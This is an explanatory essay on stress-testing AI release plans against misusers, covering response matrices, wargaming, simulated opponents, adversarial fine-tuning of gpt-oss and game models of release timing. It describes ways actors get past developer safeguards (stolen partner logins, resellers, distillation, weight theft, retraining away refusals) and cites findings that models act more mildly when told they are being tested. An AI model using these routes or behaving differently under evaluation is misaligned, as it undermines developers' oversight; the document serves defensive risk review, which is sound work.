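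Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the February post to argue for export controls it already supported. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in 2025, but OpenAI is a competitor too. Even so, the post's technical details are specific enough to be worth testing a plan against.

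Copying by one actor can also add options to another actor's row of the matrix. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If a rival developer publishes its copy as open weights, the criminal group gains a substitute.

### Attack trees, the kill chain and catalogues of past attacks

Security teams have several tools for generating entries, including the attack tree, which starts with the actor's goal at the top and branches down into the ways of reaching it. Some branches are alternatives, and others list steps that the actor must all complete. If the reviewer assigns a cost to each step, a branch that requires several steps costs the sum of those steps, and an actor who wants to spend as little as possible takes the cheapest alternative.

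Suppose a new account under Plan A requires a false identity costing $100 and a payment card costing $50, while access through the partner costs $90. The actor will use the partner. If the developer makes false identities ten times as expensive, a new account costs $1,050 and the actor still pays $90. An attack tree can therefore reveal a route that nobody has used yet, but only if someone thinks to include it.

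The cyber kill chain, associated with the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's aim. Reviewers can go through the stages and ask where the model would help the attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that too much commentary concerns AI developing exploits at scale, when the greater risk is that attackers work faster and more widely across the whole chain. A reviewer who lists responses only for the exploit stage will probably overlook that risk.

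MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers have used, grouped by purpose. MITRE ATLAS extends it to AI systems. These catalogues give reviewers a shared vocabulary and many responses they might not have thought of.

However, Zhang observes that the kill chain, ATT&CK and ATLAS are "organized around observed behavior and built retrospectively". They can include a technique only after someone has used it and someone else has noticed and reported it. A new release plan can create openings that did not exist before. For instance, no catalogue compiled before this October could contain a response to the tiers of Anthropic's expanded Cyber Verification Program. Most of the techniques involved will be old, such as lying about one's job, but the reviewer has to work out how people would use those lies to get into a particular tier.

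Established techniques can also stop indicating which actors are dangerous. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse since March 2025 and concluded that orchestration (how an actor coordinates the AI's work) now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. It wants shared frameworks for describing attacks to change as fast as the attacks do.

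### Twenty mechanisms against twelve kinds of adversary

The matrix in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) can supply more entries, though it rates governance mechanisms rather than listing adversaries' responses. It covers twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while people are using them, such as identity checks, output filters, rate limits and procedures for suspending access. Each mechanism is rated adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable against each of twelve kinds of adversary. These combine three levels of capability with four roles: the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it, the user, and the fine-tuner who retrains it.

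Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms already have commercial technology behind them, but far fewer are adequate against a capable opponent.

| Adversary's capability | Mechanisms adequate against a user | Mechanisms adequate against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Against a state-level deployer, Ansari rates seventeen mechanisms inadequate and three partial. The usual reason is that the state runs the model on its own infrastructure, where a provider's filters and logs don't reach. Reviewers can enter self-hosting in their own matrix as one of the state's responses. For any other "inadequate" rating, they can record what the adversary does to defeat the mechanism.

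Ansari rates each role separately, but an actor can change roles. A medium-capability user whom the developer bans might download an open-weight model and run it himself, which would make him a deployer. The number of adequate mechanisms would then fall from six to two. The response matrix should include that move because the ban prompts it.

The counts are only a rough guide, because one adequate mechanism may be enough to stop an actor and thirteen may share a weakness. Where providers' versions of a mechanism differ, Ansari usually rates the strongest, so an individual developer's protection may be weaker than the table suggests. The ratings against fine-tuners tend to understate protection, because they leave out the parts of output filters and similar controls that run outside the model and would survive retraining. A second rater checked how ready seven of the mechanisms were for use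 and agreed exactly on five, but did not check the adversary ratings.

### Ranking the responses and cutting the list

A matrix of five actors and six parts of the plan, with three responses per cell, has 90 entries. If reviewers need 20 minutes to play out each one, the whole matrix will take 30 hours. Keeping only the most likely and the most dangerous response for each actor leaves ten entries, which take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

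US joint intelligence doctrine requires analysts to list every potential adversary course of action before ranking any. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out this procedure in *Joint Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Joint Intelligence Preparation of the Battlespace* (2000). The list must include the courses recommended by the adversary's doctrine, those suggested by recent activity, and any that could significantly affect the friendly mission, even if they are poor choices under that doctrine. A later edition, *Joint Intelligence Preparation of the Operational Environment* (2014), kept the step of identifying possible adversary courses of action.

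Each course of action should meet five criteria, which reviewers can adapt as follows:

- Suitability: the response would serve the actor's aim.
- Feasibility: he has the time and resources, or could find a way around the shortage.
- Acceptability: he would tolerate the risk.
- Uniqueness: the response differs significantly from the others on the list.
- Consistency with doctrine: it fits how he usually works.

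The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise analysts to rule out a course of action as unfeasible only if they are highly confident that the adversary lacks the means and can't innovate. This advice has become more important for AI misuse. CyberScoop reported that, according to Anthropic's September report, AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals, so lack of skill is now a weak reason to rule out a response. The Joint Chiefs also want analysts to consider "wildcard" courses of action, which an adversary might adopt out of desperation, poor judgement or a mistaken view of the other side.

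Analysts rank the remaining courses of action by asking which offers the adversary the greatest advantage for the least risk. They should also consider whether he might choose his second or third best option to achieve surprise. His recent behaviour is evidence of what he will do, but he may have staged it. Before the 1973 war, Egyptian brigades moved up to the Suez Canal by day, and at night a single battalion drove back with its lights on so that the Israelis would think the whole force had finished an exercise and left. Someone misusing a model could similarly let the developer catch a few carelessly run accounts while he works through a reseller.

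For Plan A, the ten surviving entries might look like this. The brackets show the column each came from.

| Actor | Most likely | Most dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Casual misuser | Gives up after a few refusals (safeguards) | Uses an open-weight model that someone else has altered (safeguards) |
| Criminal group | Buys access from a customer of the partner (recipients) | Resells that access to other groups (recipients) |
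| Lone researcher | Switches to a substitute (safeguards) | Divides his planning into harmless-looking requests (safeguards) |
| Rival developer | Copies outputs through resellers (recipients) | Publishes the copy as open weights (withdrawal) |
| State unit | Poses as a business customer (recipients) | Steals the weights (withdrawal) |

No entry in this table comes from the timing, detection or speed-of-correction columns. This is a serious loss because the comparison between Plans A and B depended on the 37 days the developer might need to tighten the partner's access. The reviewers cut the best test of that delay, which was the criminal group's plan to finish before the weekly logs arrive. They should keep at least one entry for every column, which here means 13 entries instead of 10.

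Choosing by actor can also remove a response that all the actors use often. Suppose five actors make equal numbers of attempts. Each uses a different favourite response 40% of the time, and all five use a reseller 30% of the time as their second choice. The reseller then accounts for 30% of all attempts, while each favourite accounts for 8% (40% ÷ 5), or slightly more if other actors sometimes use it. The pruned list still omits the reseller unless it is some actor's most dangerous response. To prevent this, reviewers can sort the 90 entries by response before pruning and keep any response that appears in most rows.

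Reviewers should also write responses as a single entry if an actor would naturally use them together. GTG-1002, for example, used a false identity and divided its tasks. If a matrix lists these separately, reviewers might keep only one and lose the combination.

The ranking also depends on the plan, since an actor's most likely response to Plan A may be pointless under Plan B. But a fair comparison requires testing both plans against the same responses. The simplest solution is to rank the responses separately for each plan, combine the short lists, and test both plans against the combined list. With two plans and no extra entries, that list has at most 20 responses.

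### When to stop and how to look for omissions

Reviewers can always invent another response, so they need a rule for when to stop. They can use the Joint Chiefs' uniqueness criterion, which treats a course of action as a variation if it is not significantly different from the others. In a release review, a response can count as new if it would need a different counteraction. Paying with a card from another bank is a variation, since the developer can still close the account. Buying access from a reseller is new, because the reseller still has thousands of other accounts after the developer closes one.

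The reviewers can stop when the list covers the doctrine's minimum contents and two people who did not help write the list have each gone through every row and found only variations on responses already listed. If only the original team checked it, finding nothing new might just mean that they had run out of ideas.

Reviewers can use a method ecologists developed for counting fish to estimate roughly how many responses they have missed. Two reviewers draw up lists separately. If one finds 24 distinct responses, the other finds 20, and 16 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 24 × 20 ÷ 16 = 30. Together they have found 24 + 20 − 16 = 28, so about two are missing. If only eight appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 60 and they would have found 36. About 24 would then be missing, which is a good reason to keep looking. The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently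 and that every response is about equally easy to think of. If both have read the same threat reports, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

Recorded cases can expose some of these shared blind spots. The reviewer takes a case that nobody used in writing the list, breaks it into steps, and looks for an entry that matches each step. In Anthropic's February account of copying, for example, the kinds of response described earlier cover the false identities, the resellers and the copying itself. They don't cover replacing banned accounts and carrying on, which belongs under speed of correction, or MiniMax's switch to the newest model within a day, which belongs under timing. The reviewer should add both to the matrix.

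Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel it has found, and are not typical misuse. They are therefore useful for finding responses missing from the list, but a poor guide to which responses are most likely.

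## Playing out each response

A response matrix lists what each actor might do. It doesn't show what the developer would know at that moment, or whether it could act in time. To find out, reviewers play the response as a turn, with one person making the actor's decisions and another making the developer's. A turn has five steps:

1. The judge states the part of the release plan under test, including its dates and safeguards.
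2. The opposing player reads the actor's profile and whatever the actor could find out about the plan, then writes down a response.
3. The judge works out when the first sign of that response would reach the developer and shows the developer's player only that sign. The developer's player writes down a counteraction that the real staff could carry out in the time left.
4. The judge decides what happened and gives a reason.
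5. Someone records which assumption failed, if any did.

Groups tend to get the third step wrong. If everyone sits at one table, the person playing the developer has already heard the attack and will claim to discover it within the hour. Using two rooms or passing folded notes is enough to prevent this.

A developer can copy a military form to record each response. Marine Corps University's *5-28 WG Worksheet* has staff write down the action, reaction and counteraction, along with timing, civilian reactions, and the assets and capabilities the operation requires. A release review would also record which assumption failed.

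### One turn of a defender-first release

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding software flaws and plans to give 40 organisations access for 90 days before releasing it to the public. Their employees log in with a password. The developer receives usage logs once a week, and its analyst takes two days to read them. The organisation concerned then has three days to say whether any unusual use was its own. Software vendors need 30 days to repair a flaw after the developer reports it. The figures in this example are invented.

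The opposing player plays a five-person criminal group that wants money within a week. He writes that the group buys a stolen login belonging to a partner's employee and starts work on day 20, just after a weekly log has gone out. The judge rules that the group finds its first usable flaw on day 22 and another every two days after that.

| Day | What happens | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
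| 20 | The group logs in as the employee | Nothing |
| 22 | It finds its first usable flaw | Nothing |
| 27 | It has attacked a company and collected its money; the weekly log arrives | One account is unusually busy |
| 29 | The analyst flags the account | It may be misuse or a hard-working employee |
| 32 | The partner denies the use; the developer closes the account and reports six flaws | What the group found |
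| 62 | Vendors finish the repairs | The flaws no longer work on updated systems |

The account stays open for only 12 days, partly because the developer was lucky. The judge gave the analyst a 50% chance of noticing the account in any one log, and a coin toss determined that the analyst noticed it in the first. At those odds, the analyst misses one log on average, which adds 7 days, so over many plays the time open would average 19 days.

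The developer's player will probably ask for daily logs. The log then arrives on day 21. If the analyst can spot anything odd in a single day's traffic, the analyst flags the account on day 23 and the developer closes it on day 26. By then the group has three flaws instead of six. But it has had the first one since day 22, and the vendors won't repair it until day 56, so the group still gets its money by day 27.

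The failed assumption was that the developer would detect misuse before it did harm. Against this group, only a safeguard that works before day 22 would help, such as requiring a physical security key for each login or allowing partners to examine only their own software. Daily logs would help much more against a state unit that wants to keep its access for months, because they would halve the number of flaws it collects before losing access.

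The judge also has to consider what the group would have done without the release. If a substitute would have found the same flaw in the same week, the turn shows a weakness in the plan but no uplift from the release.

### Why two people should play the turn

Forecasting experiments provide the main evidence against having one informed person write all of this as a story, which could be done in half an hour. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) compared three ways of predicting what parties to a conflict will decide. It used eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a corporate takeover and a 1975 quarrel between Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates. Participants read a description of a conflict, usually disguised, and chose the decision they expected from a short list. Guessing at random would have been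 right 28% of the time.

Some students made forecasts using only their judgement. Game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, also made forecasts. Other students acted out the conflict in the roles of the parties, and Green counted the decision they reached as their forecast.

| Conflict | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Students acting the roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over public funding | 5% | 6% | 29% |
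| Takeover of a telephone company | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Iraq and Syria's water dispute | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Average of all eight conflicts | 31% | 31% | 62% |
| Number of forecasts | 354 | 101 | 105 |

The role-players beat the game theorists on all eight conflicts. More experience didn't seem to help the game theorists, since those with under five years were right 38% of the time and the others 29%. Before seeing any results, 77 academics, students and practitioners expected the game theorists to do better, with median guesses of 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

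Combining several plays worked better still. The most common role-play result was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, while the most common forecast among game theorists was correct in three. This supports playing an important response more than once, though that takes a lot of people. In the first round of the research, *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used 933 role-players to produce 158 forecasts, or about six people for each.

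Eight conflicts is a small sample, as Green says. He also found no sign that the game theorists had built formal models, so he tested their judgement more than game theory itself. For six of the eight conflicts, he compiled the list of possible decisions after the conflict was over, which a reviewer can't do before a system is released.

Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argues that the first study was, if anything, biased in favour of game theory, because the game theorists had volunteered and cared about the subject, while many of the students had not chosen to take part. Role-playing also kept its lead when he removed each conflict in turn. But Armstrong was not neutral, since he had developed several of the test conflicts himself and had told Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded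 reasonably to reviewers' substantive concerns. He did this because he expected reviewers to reject such unwelcome findings. He asked someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work, and that replication would be worth more than his own endorsement.

A later experiment by Green and Armstrong, *Role Thinking*, is more awkward for reviewers because it found little benefit in putting yourself in the opponent's shoes, which experts often recommend. The researchers asked 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 undergraduates to think about how each party would see the situation in nine conflicts. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

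A reviewer who fills in a response matrix alone is doing much the same thing as those students. The matrix is still useful for listing possibilities, since the experiment tested whether people could pick the right one from a list. But its "most likely" labels deserve little trust until somebody has played out the turns.

### Whether the results carry over to anonymous misuse

All of Green's conflicts had identifiable parties, and he describes the method as suited to small numbers of decision makers with much at stake. Fraudsters, by contrast, never meet with the developer, and there may be ten thousand of them.

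Some parts of a release plan do resemble Green's cases. If the developer wants a partner to accept stricter terms, two identifiable organisations with their own interests have to negotiate. Role-playing that negotiation would probably estimate the delay better than asking the developer's lawyers. In repeated contests, such as a developer banning a reseller's accounts while the reseller opens new ones, each side also reacts to the other, even though they never speak.

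Playing out responses works least well for casual misusers. The question about them is usually what share will switch to another route, and one player can make only one choice. Even ten players aren't a representative sample of misusers. The developer's own records, such as how many blocked users came back last time, are better evidence here.

Armstrong's comment discusses the one early case that didn't simulate interaction, a decision about whether to keep selling a drug called Panalba. The game theorists did better than the role-players in that case, but the role-players were still right 76% of the time, compared with 34% for unaided judgement. Acting a role may therefore help even without an opponent to react to, though this is only one case.

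A developer could test role-playing on past episodes of misuse of its own systems. It would disguise the episodes and have people who don't know the outcomes play the actor. If each of eight episodes had three equally plausible outcomes, someone guessing at random would get six or more right only about 2% of the time. A score that high would be decent evidence that role-playing works for misuse too, at least for misuse the developer detected.

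### Players, judges and when to stop

*Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) advises that players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent. For a criminal group, the closest match a developer can find is usually a fraud investigator or someone who has spent years reading abuse reports. The person who designed the identity check should not play the criminal, because he knows what it was meant to stop and will tend to try exactly that. Armstrong told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that his participants received their roles before they read about the situation. Opposing players should likewise receive their roles before they read the release plan, because otherwise they will read it as employees.

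The person who would handle the incident should play the developer. A head of safety may say "we suspend the partner", but the person on call would know that this needs a lawyer's approval, which may be hard to get on a Saturday.

Choosing the judge is harder. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist, argues that judges are a game's dominant players because they control the reality that everyone else sees. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) applies his work to AI evaluation. In the worked turn, the outcome depended almost entirely on the judge's figure of two days per flaw.

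Epstein measured how much a judge's freedom to set the odds affects outcomes. He had AI judges rule on whether 378 actions succeeded, taken from nine scripted games about AI agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The judge set a target number for each action, and a 20-sided die decided the result, with the same rolls in every run. Running the same judge again changed 3 to 6% of the outcomes when judges started from a rulebook's odds and could adjust them, compared with 14 to 16% when they set the odds on their own.

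This suggests writing down the odds before play, such as the analyst's 50%, and letting the judge depart from them only with a stated reason. A judge who starts from bad odds will still be consistently wrong, and Epstein says he measured how far rulings move, not which ruling is right. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its judges were AI models, so human judges might be more or less steady.

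Wargamers also commonly advise rotating the judges, or using a panel and taking the median of its members' estimates. Epstein also tried recording how much panel members disagreed as a way to spot unreliable rulings, but this didn't work in his test.

The group can stop playing a response once the developer can't counter it in time, since the plan has then failed against that actor. It can also stop when the actor's best remaining move was already possible without the release. If neither happens after three or four turns, another turn usually can't change the reviewers' choice between plans, but they should check whether it could.

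At 20 minutes each, the 13 responses on the earlier shortlist take 4 hours and 20 minutes to play once and nearly 22 hours to play five times. It makes more sense to play each one once, then use new players to replay the two or three that determine which plan looks better.

### Language models as opponents

A language model can play the same turn hundreds of times overnight, so developers will be tempted to use one as the opposing player. Researchers are already building such opponents for security exercises. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), for example, gives AI agents the profiles of known hacking groups and has them attack a network that an AI defender protects in real time.

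Sceptics such as Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that wargames are meant to study human judgement, but language models playing them produce data about language models. They were responding to headlines about Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. They think the models partly reflect what strategists publish, which has far more about threats than about backing down. Writing about cybercrime probably has a similar bias, since people tend to write up the clever attacks.

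In League and Dawson's games (*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, 2026), by contrast, two nuclear-armed states run by AI players kept finding ways out of a crisis, even after one side received extra weapons. The first game included nuclear demonstrations, but the players attacked with nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave the side with extra weapons an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the goal or some other difference from Payne's set-up mattered. In a release review, one line in the actor's profile, such as "wants money within a week", could affect the result more than the release plan does.

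Running the model more often doesn't fix this. League and Dawson point out that every copy of a model has the same biases, so a thousand runs measure that model very precisely but may still be wrong about people. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the state of the world. A simulated fraudster might likewise repeat a famous fraud under every plan.

A review also needs opponents that differ from one another, and models may be poor at playing them. Payne's paper cites an earlier comparison with national security experts, in which models were more aggressive than the humans and failed to capture meaningful variation between opponents. If a "lone researcher" and a "state unit" make the same moves, the work on their profiles has been wasted. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) surveys research in which models reproduce human behaviour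 fairly well on average, but become more deterministic as they become more capable. Some of the studies it covers found models more cooperative than people, the opposite of the error in the crisis games, so there is no single correction a reviewer could apply.

Models may also behave differently when the prompt mentions a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start a war in 32 scenarios. Adding one sentence, which told the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values, lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness fell in all 20 models. The number of models for which the chance of success was the most important factor also fell, from 17 to eight.

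That was a very direct hint, and decisions about war differ greatly from decisions about how to commit fraud. But the prompt for a simulated opponent could easily mention a safety review, and if that made the opponent milder, the safeguards would look better than they are. Reviewers can check by running the turn with and without any mention of a review. If the moves change, they should discard both sets, because they can't tell which is closer to what a person would do.

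Models still seem useful in a smaller role, with a person choosing each move. Panda and Reddie suggest using them to help human players think through an adversary's likely responses, or to help the people running the game judge whether an unusual move is plausible. League and Dawson are more hopeful about AI players, but they first want experiments that calibrate the models against an external reference, which nobody has yet done for misuse.

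### Testing a response by experiment

A developer can sometimes carry out the adversary's response itself. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it retrained a copy to be harmful.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversary who has technical expertise, strong computing infrastructure and a budget of perhaps several million dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers then took that role, using OpenAI's own training methods. They retrained one version of the model to stop refusing requests, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

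The model was easy to retrain so that it refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. A plan that relied on refusals would therefore have failed at once against this actor.

Adding dangerous skill was harder. In biology, the retrained model improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below o3, an OpenAI model with unreleased weights, on all but one of the internal tests, and below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the rival open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

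In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Without hints, every model failed every exercise on a simulated network. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They note that a well-funded group searching public code in private might accept that many tries, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably wouldn't. The significance of a laboratory result can therefore depend on which actor the reviewers have in mind.

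OpenAI compared these results with its threshold for "High" capability, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create known biological threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss's score. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

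Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did, including their small training sets and simple tools. But they didn't retrain the rival open models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. They also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each is only slightly better than the last.

The result will also become outdated, because anyone who kept the August 2025 weights can apply training methods and tools that appeared later. The experiment could establish only what a capable attacker could do with the model. The players have to judge whether someone with several million dollars would choose gpt-oss over a stronger substitute.

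### Signs of a poor exercise

A poor exercise can be hard for its participants to recognise, partly because many organisations have no standard for a good one. According to a U.S. Army bulletin, wargaming by Army staffs has come to depend on ad hoc rules and the hope that some officer is interested in it.

It is a bad sign if the player acting as the adversary thinks like the staff. He may attack the safeguard the developer is proudest of, use a detail only an employee would know, or stop after one refusal because the planners expect him to. Reviewers can compare his moves with the matrix they wrote beforehand. If all his moves over 13 turns were already in the matrix, he has probably been choosing from the staff's list.

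Safeguards that always win are also a warning sign. If reviewers expect the developer to win about 80% of turns, and the turns are independent, thirteen wins in a row should happen only about 5% of the time (0.8¹³). Such a streak is possible, but reviewers should check for problems with the judge or the opponent before crediting the safeguards.

The judge may also have a stake in the release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, is part of the company whose launch it was assessing. That doesn't make its conclusion wrong, and outsiders can use the published methods to challenge it. In a played exercise, the equivalent protection is to give an outsider the record of each turn without the rulings and ask them to rule again. The reviewers should then compare the two sets of rulings one by one, because similar totals can hide disagreements. Epstein's panel of four AI judges reversed 40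 of the rulebook's 378 results, but the number of successes changed by only eight because the reversals nearly cancelled out.

Finally, managers may reject a result only because it surprises them. In 1999, executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, played the managers of rival generators to find out how a new market would behave. According to Green, the executives ignored how they had behaved in the exercise because it was so far from what they believed. One of them later said the exercise "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost."

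## Calculating which release plan holds up best

Once reviewers have played out the important responses, they know roughly how well each plan does against each response. To combine those results into a choice between plans, they can assume that every actor will find their best response, as game theorists usually do, or they can give each response a probability. With Plans A and B, reviewers can end up choosing a different plan depending on which method they use.

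### The leader-follower game

In a Stackelberg game, or leader-follower game, one player commits to a move and the other sees it before choosing their own. This model fits a release plan fairly well, since the developer announces much of the plan and actors can learn more by trying the system.

Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, solve the game by starting with the second player. Suppose the developer chooses a plan *d* and the actor chooses a response *a*. *V*(*d*, *a*) is the payoff that the actor expects from that pair, and *U*(*d*, *a*) is the payoff that the developer expects. The actor's best response is:

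BR(*d*) = the *a* that maximises *V*(*d*, *a*)

The developer works this out for every plan and then chooses:

the *d* that maximises *U*(*d*, BR(*d*))

Under Plan A, the actor goes through the partner because 40% of attempts succeed there, compared with 5% on the other route. Plan B limits his success rate to 20% on either route, so the developer chooses it.

The calculation is short, but the developer has to know what the actor wants and believes. Banks and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic in security, where people hide their aims and beliefs. They also complain that game theory tends to produce pessimistic and expensive solutions, because it assumes that the opponent will do the most damaging thing. DHS made a similar complaint in 2008 about assuming that attackers are all-knowing. Banks and colleagues don't think any of their objections is decisive, and assuming a best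 response seems reasonable for an organised group that tries every route before committing to one.

### Giving each response a probability

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, introduced an alternative, which they applied mainly to auctions, where a bidder has to guess what a rival will offer. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, then used it for decisions about terrorism. In adversarial risk analysis, the developer replaces the certain best response with a probability for each response, and chooses:

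the *d* that maximises the sum, over all responses *a*, of *p*(*a* | *d*) × *U*(*d*, *a*)

Here *p*(*a* | *d*) is the developer's probability that the actor will choose response *a* after seeing plan *d*. It changes whenever the plan changes, a dependence that DHS's event tree lacked.

Banks and colleagues say that the probabilities of the actor's choices are the hardest part to obtain. They suggest estimating them by simulation:

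1. Write down what the reviewers don't know about the actor, such as his costs and beliefs, as ranges with probabilities.
2. Draw one value from each range, which gives one possible actor.
3. Find the best response for that actor.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often each response comes out best.

Plan A can be calculated by hand, here with invented figures. Suppose each success is worth $1,000 to an actor, new accounts are free, and access through the partner costs between $0 and $500 per attempt, with every price equally likely. Half of the actors know that 40% of attempts through the partner succeed. The others believe the partner route is no easier than a new account, so they never pay for it.

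An actor who knows about the partner expects $400 minus the price from that route, and $50 from a new account. He uses the partner if the price is below $350, which is true 70% of the time. The probability that an actor uses the partner is therefore 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%, and the success rate under Plan A is 5% + 35% × 0.35 = 17.25%. This is lower than Plan B's 20%, so the recommendation switches to Plan A.

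Which plan is better depends on how many actors know about the partner. Plan A stops being better when about 43% of attempts go through the partner, which happens when about 61% of actors know about it (0.43 ÷ 0.7). The reviewers assumed 50%, which is close enough to 61% that they should look for evidence of how many actors know before relying on either answer.

Game theory and adversarial risk analysis are mathematically closer than this example might suggest. A game theorist can also handle an opponent of unknown type by giving each possible type a probability. Banks and colleagues prove that this version of the game gives the same answer as adversarial risk analysis when the attacker moves second and has seen the defence. In practice, the disagreement is about whether the reviewers know the actor's payoffs and beliefs or have only a distribution over them.

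Some actors don't calculate, and for them Banks and colleagues use a formula based on past behaviour. The reviewers start with a small count for each response, add the number of times they have seen it, and divide by the total for all responses. If they start with one for each of the two routes and 6 of 18 blocked users moved to the partner, the estimated chance of that move is (1 + 6) ÷ (2 + 18) = 35%. This formula suits casual misusers better than the simulation does. But the 18 cases come from an earlier plan, so the estimate can go wrong in the same way as the 90% figure in the original example.

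Uncertainty about which response an actor will choose should come from uncertainty about his payoffs. Making each response's probability proportional to its payoff is simpler, but it implies that an actor who expects $300 from the partner and $50 from a new account would use the partner 86% of the time. Rios and Rios Insua object to an earlier method of this kind because someone who maximises his payoff would always take the $300.

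Both methods can include a counteraction. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) adds one as a third move, in which the defender recovers from the attack.

People may not use the probabilities well unless they also calculate the final success rates. In *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), 80 people defended a small simulated network against an automated attacker for 40 rounds. Half saw only the payoffs and results, and half also saw forecasts that took the attacker's behaviour into account. The forecasts produced no statistically reliable improvement overall. This is weak evidence, because the attacker moved mostly at random in the early rounds and the groups were too small to detect anything but a fairly large effect. Still, it is a reason to compute those rates instead of handing a committee a table of probabilities.

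### A race between the exploit and the patch

*The Oracle's Gambit*, by Christoph Landolt and three colleagues, applies the leader-follower game to the timing of a release. The players are an AI lab, a defender and an adversary. The lab moves first and has three options for a new model. It can release the model publicly at once, give it to the defender immediately and to the adversary after a chosen number of weeks, or withhold it from both for the whole game, which lasts 48 weekly rounds.

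The defender then tries to patch up to three software flaws while the adversary tries to exploit them, with each taking one action per round. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. The adversary only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once a patch is out, the adversary can also find the flaw by working backwards from the patch. A full attack does one unit of damage to the defender per week, reduced by the share of users who have installed the patch.

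An AI model affects the race by changing the chance that an action succeeds in a given week. The researchers estimated these weekly success rates for five models, including the two in the table.

| Action | Who takes it | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Both | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | Adversary | 14% | 26% |
| Work backwards from a patch | Adversary | 17% | 29% |
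| Write a patch | Defender | 24% | 31% |
| Test the patch | Defender | 29% | 37% |

An action with a 31% chance of success takes 1 ÷ 0.31, or about 3.2 weeks, on average. Adding up these waits, plus one week for the defender to ship the patch, gives the average length of each side's race for a single flaw:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Adversary has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
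|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

A public release puts the defender three weeks behind the adversary, while a defender-first release puts the defender about a week and a half ahead. These calculations use the paper's average rates and leave out the adversary's option of reverse-engineering a patch.

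The researchers solve the full game by backward induction, working from the last round back to the first. For example, suppose the adversary has found a flaw but has no exploit, and the defender won't ship a patch in time. With one round left, he can do no damage, because writing the exploit would use up the round. With two rounds left, an adversary using Mythos Preview has a 26% chance of getting an exploit and attacking once, so the expected damage is 0.26. With three rounds left, he has a 26% chance of attacking twice and a 74% chance of ending up in the two-round position, so the expected damage is 0.26 × 2 + 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.71. With Opus 4.6, whose rate is 14%, the same calculation for three rounds gives 0.40.

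The full calculation repeats this for every combination of progress that the two sides could have made. In each one, it finds the moves that are best for each side against the other's best moves. When it reaches the first round, it gives the defender's expected result for that window. The lab then subtracts its own cost:

lab's payoff = defender's welfare − cost of delay per week × weeks withheld

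It repeats the whole procedure for every possible window and chooses the one with the highest payoff.

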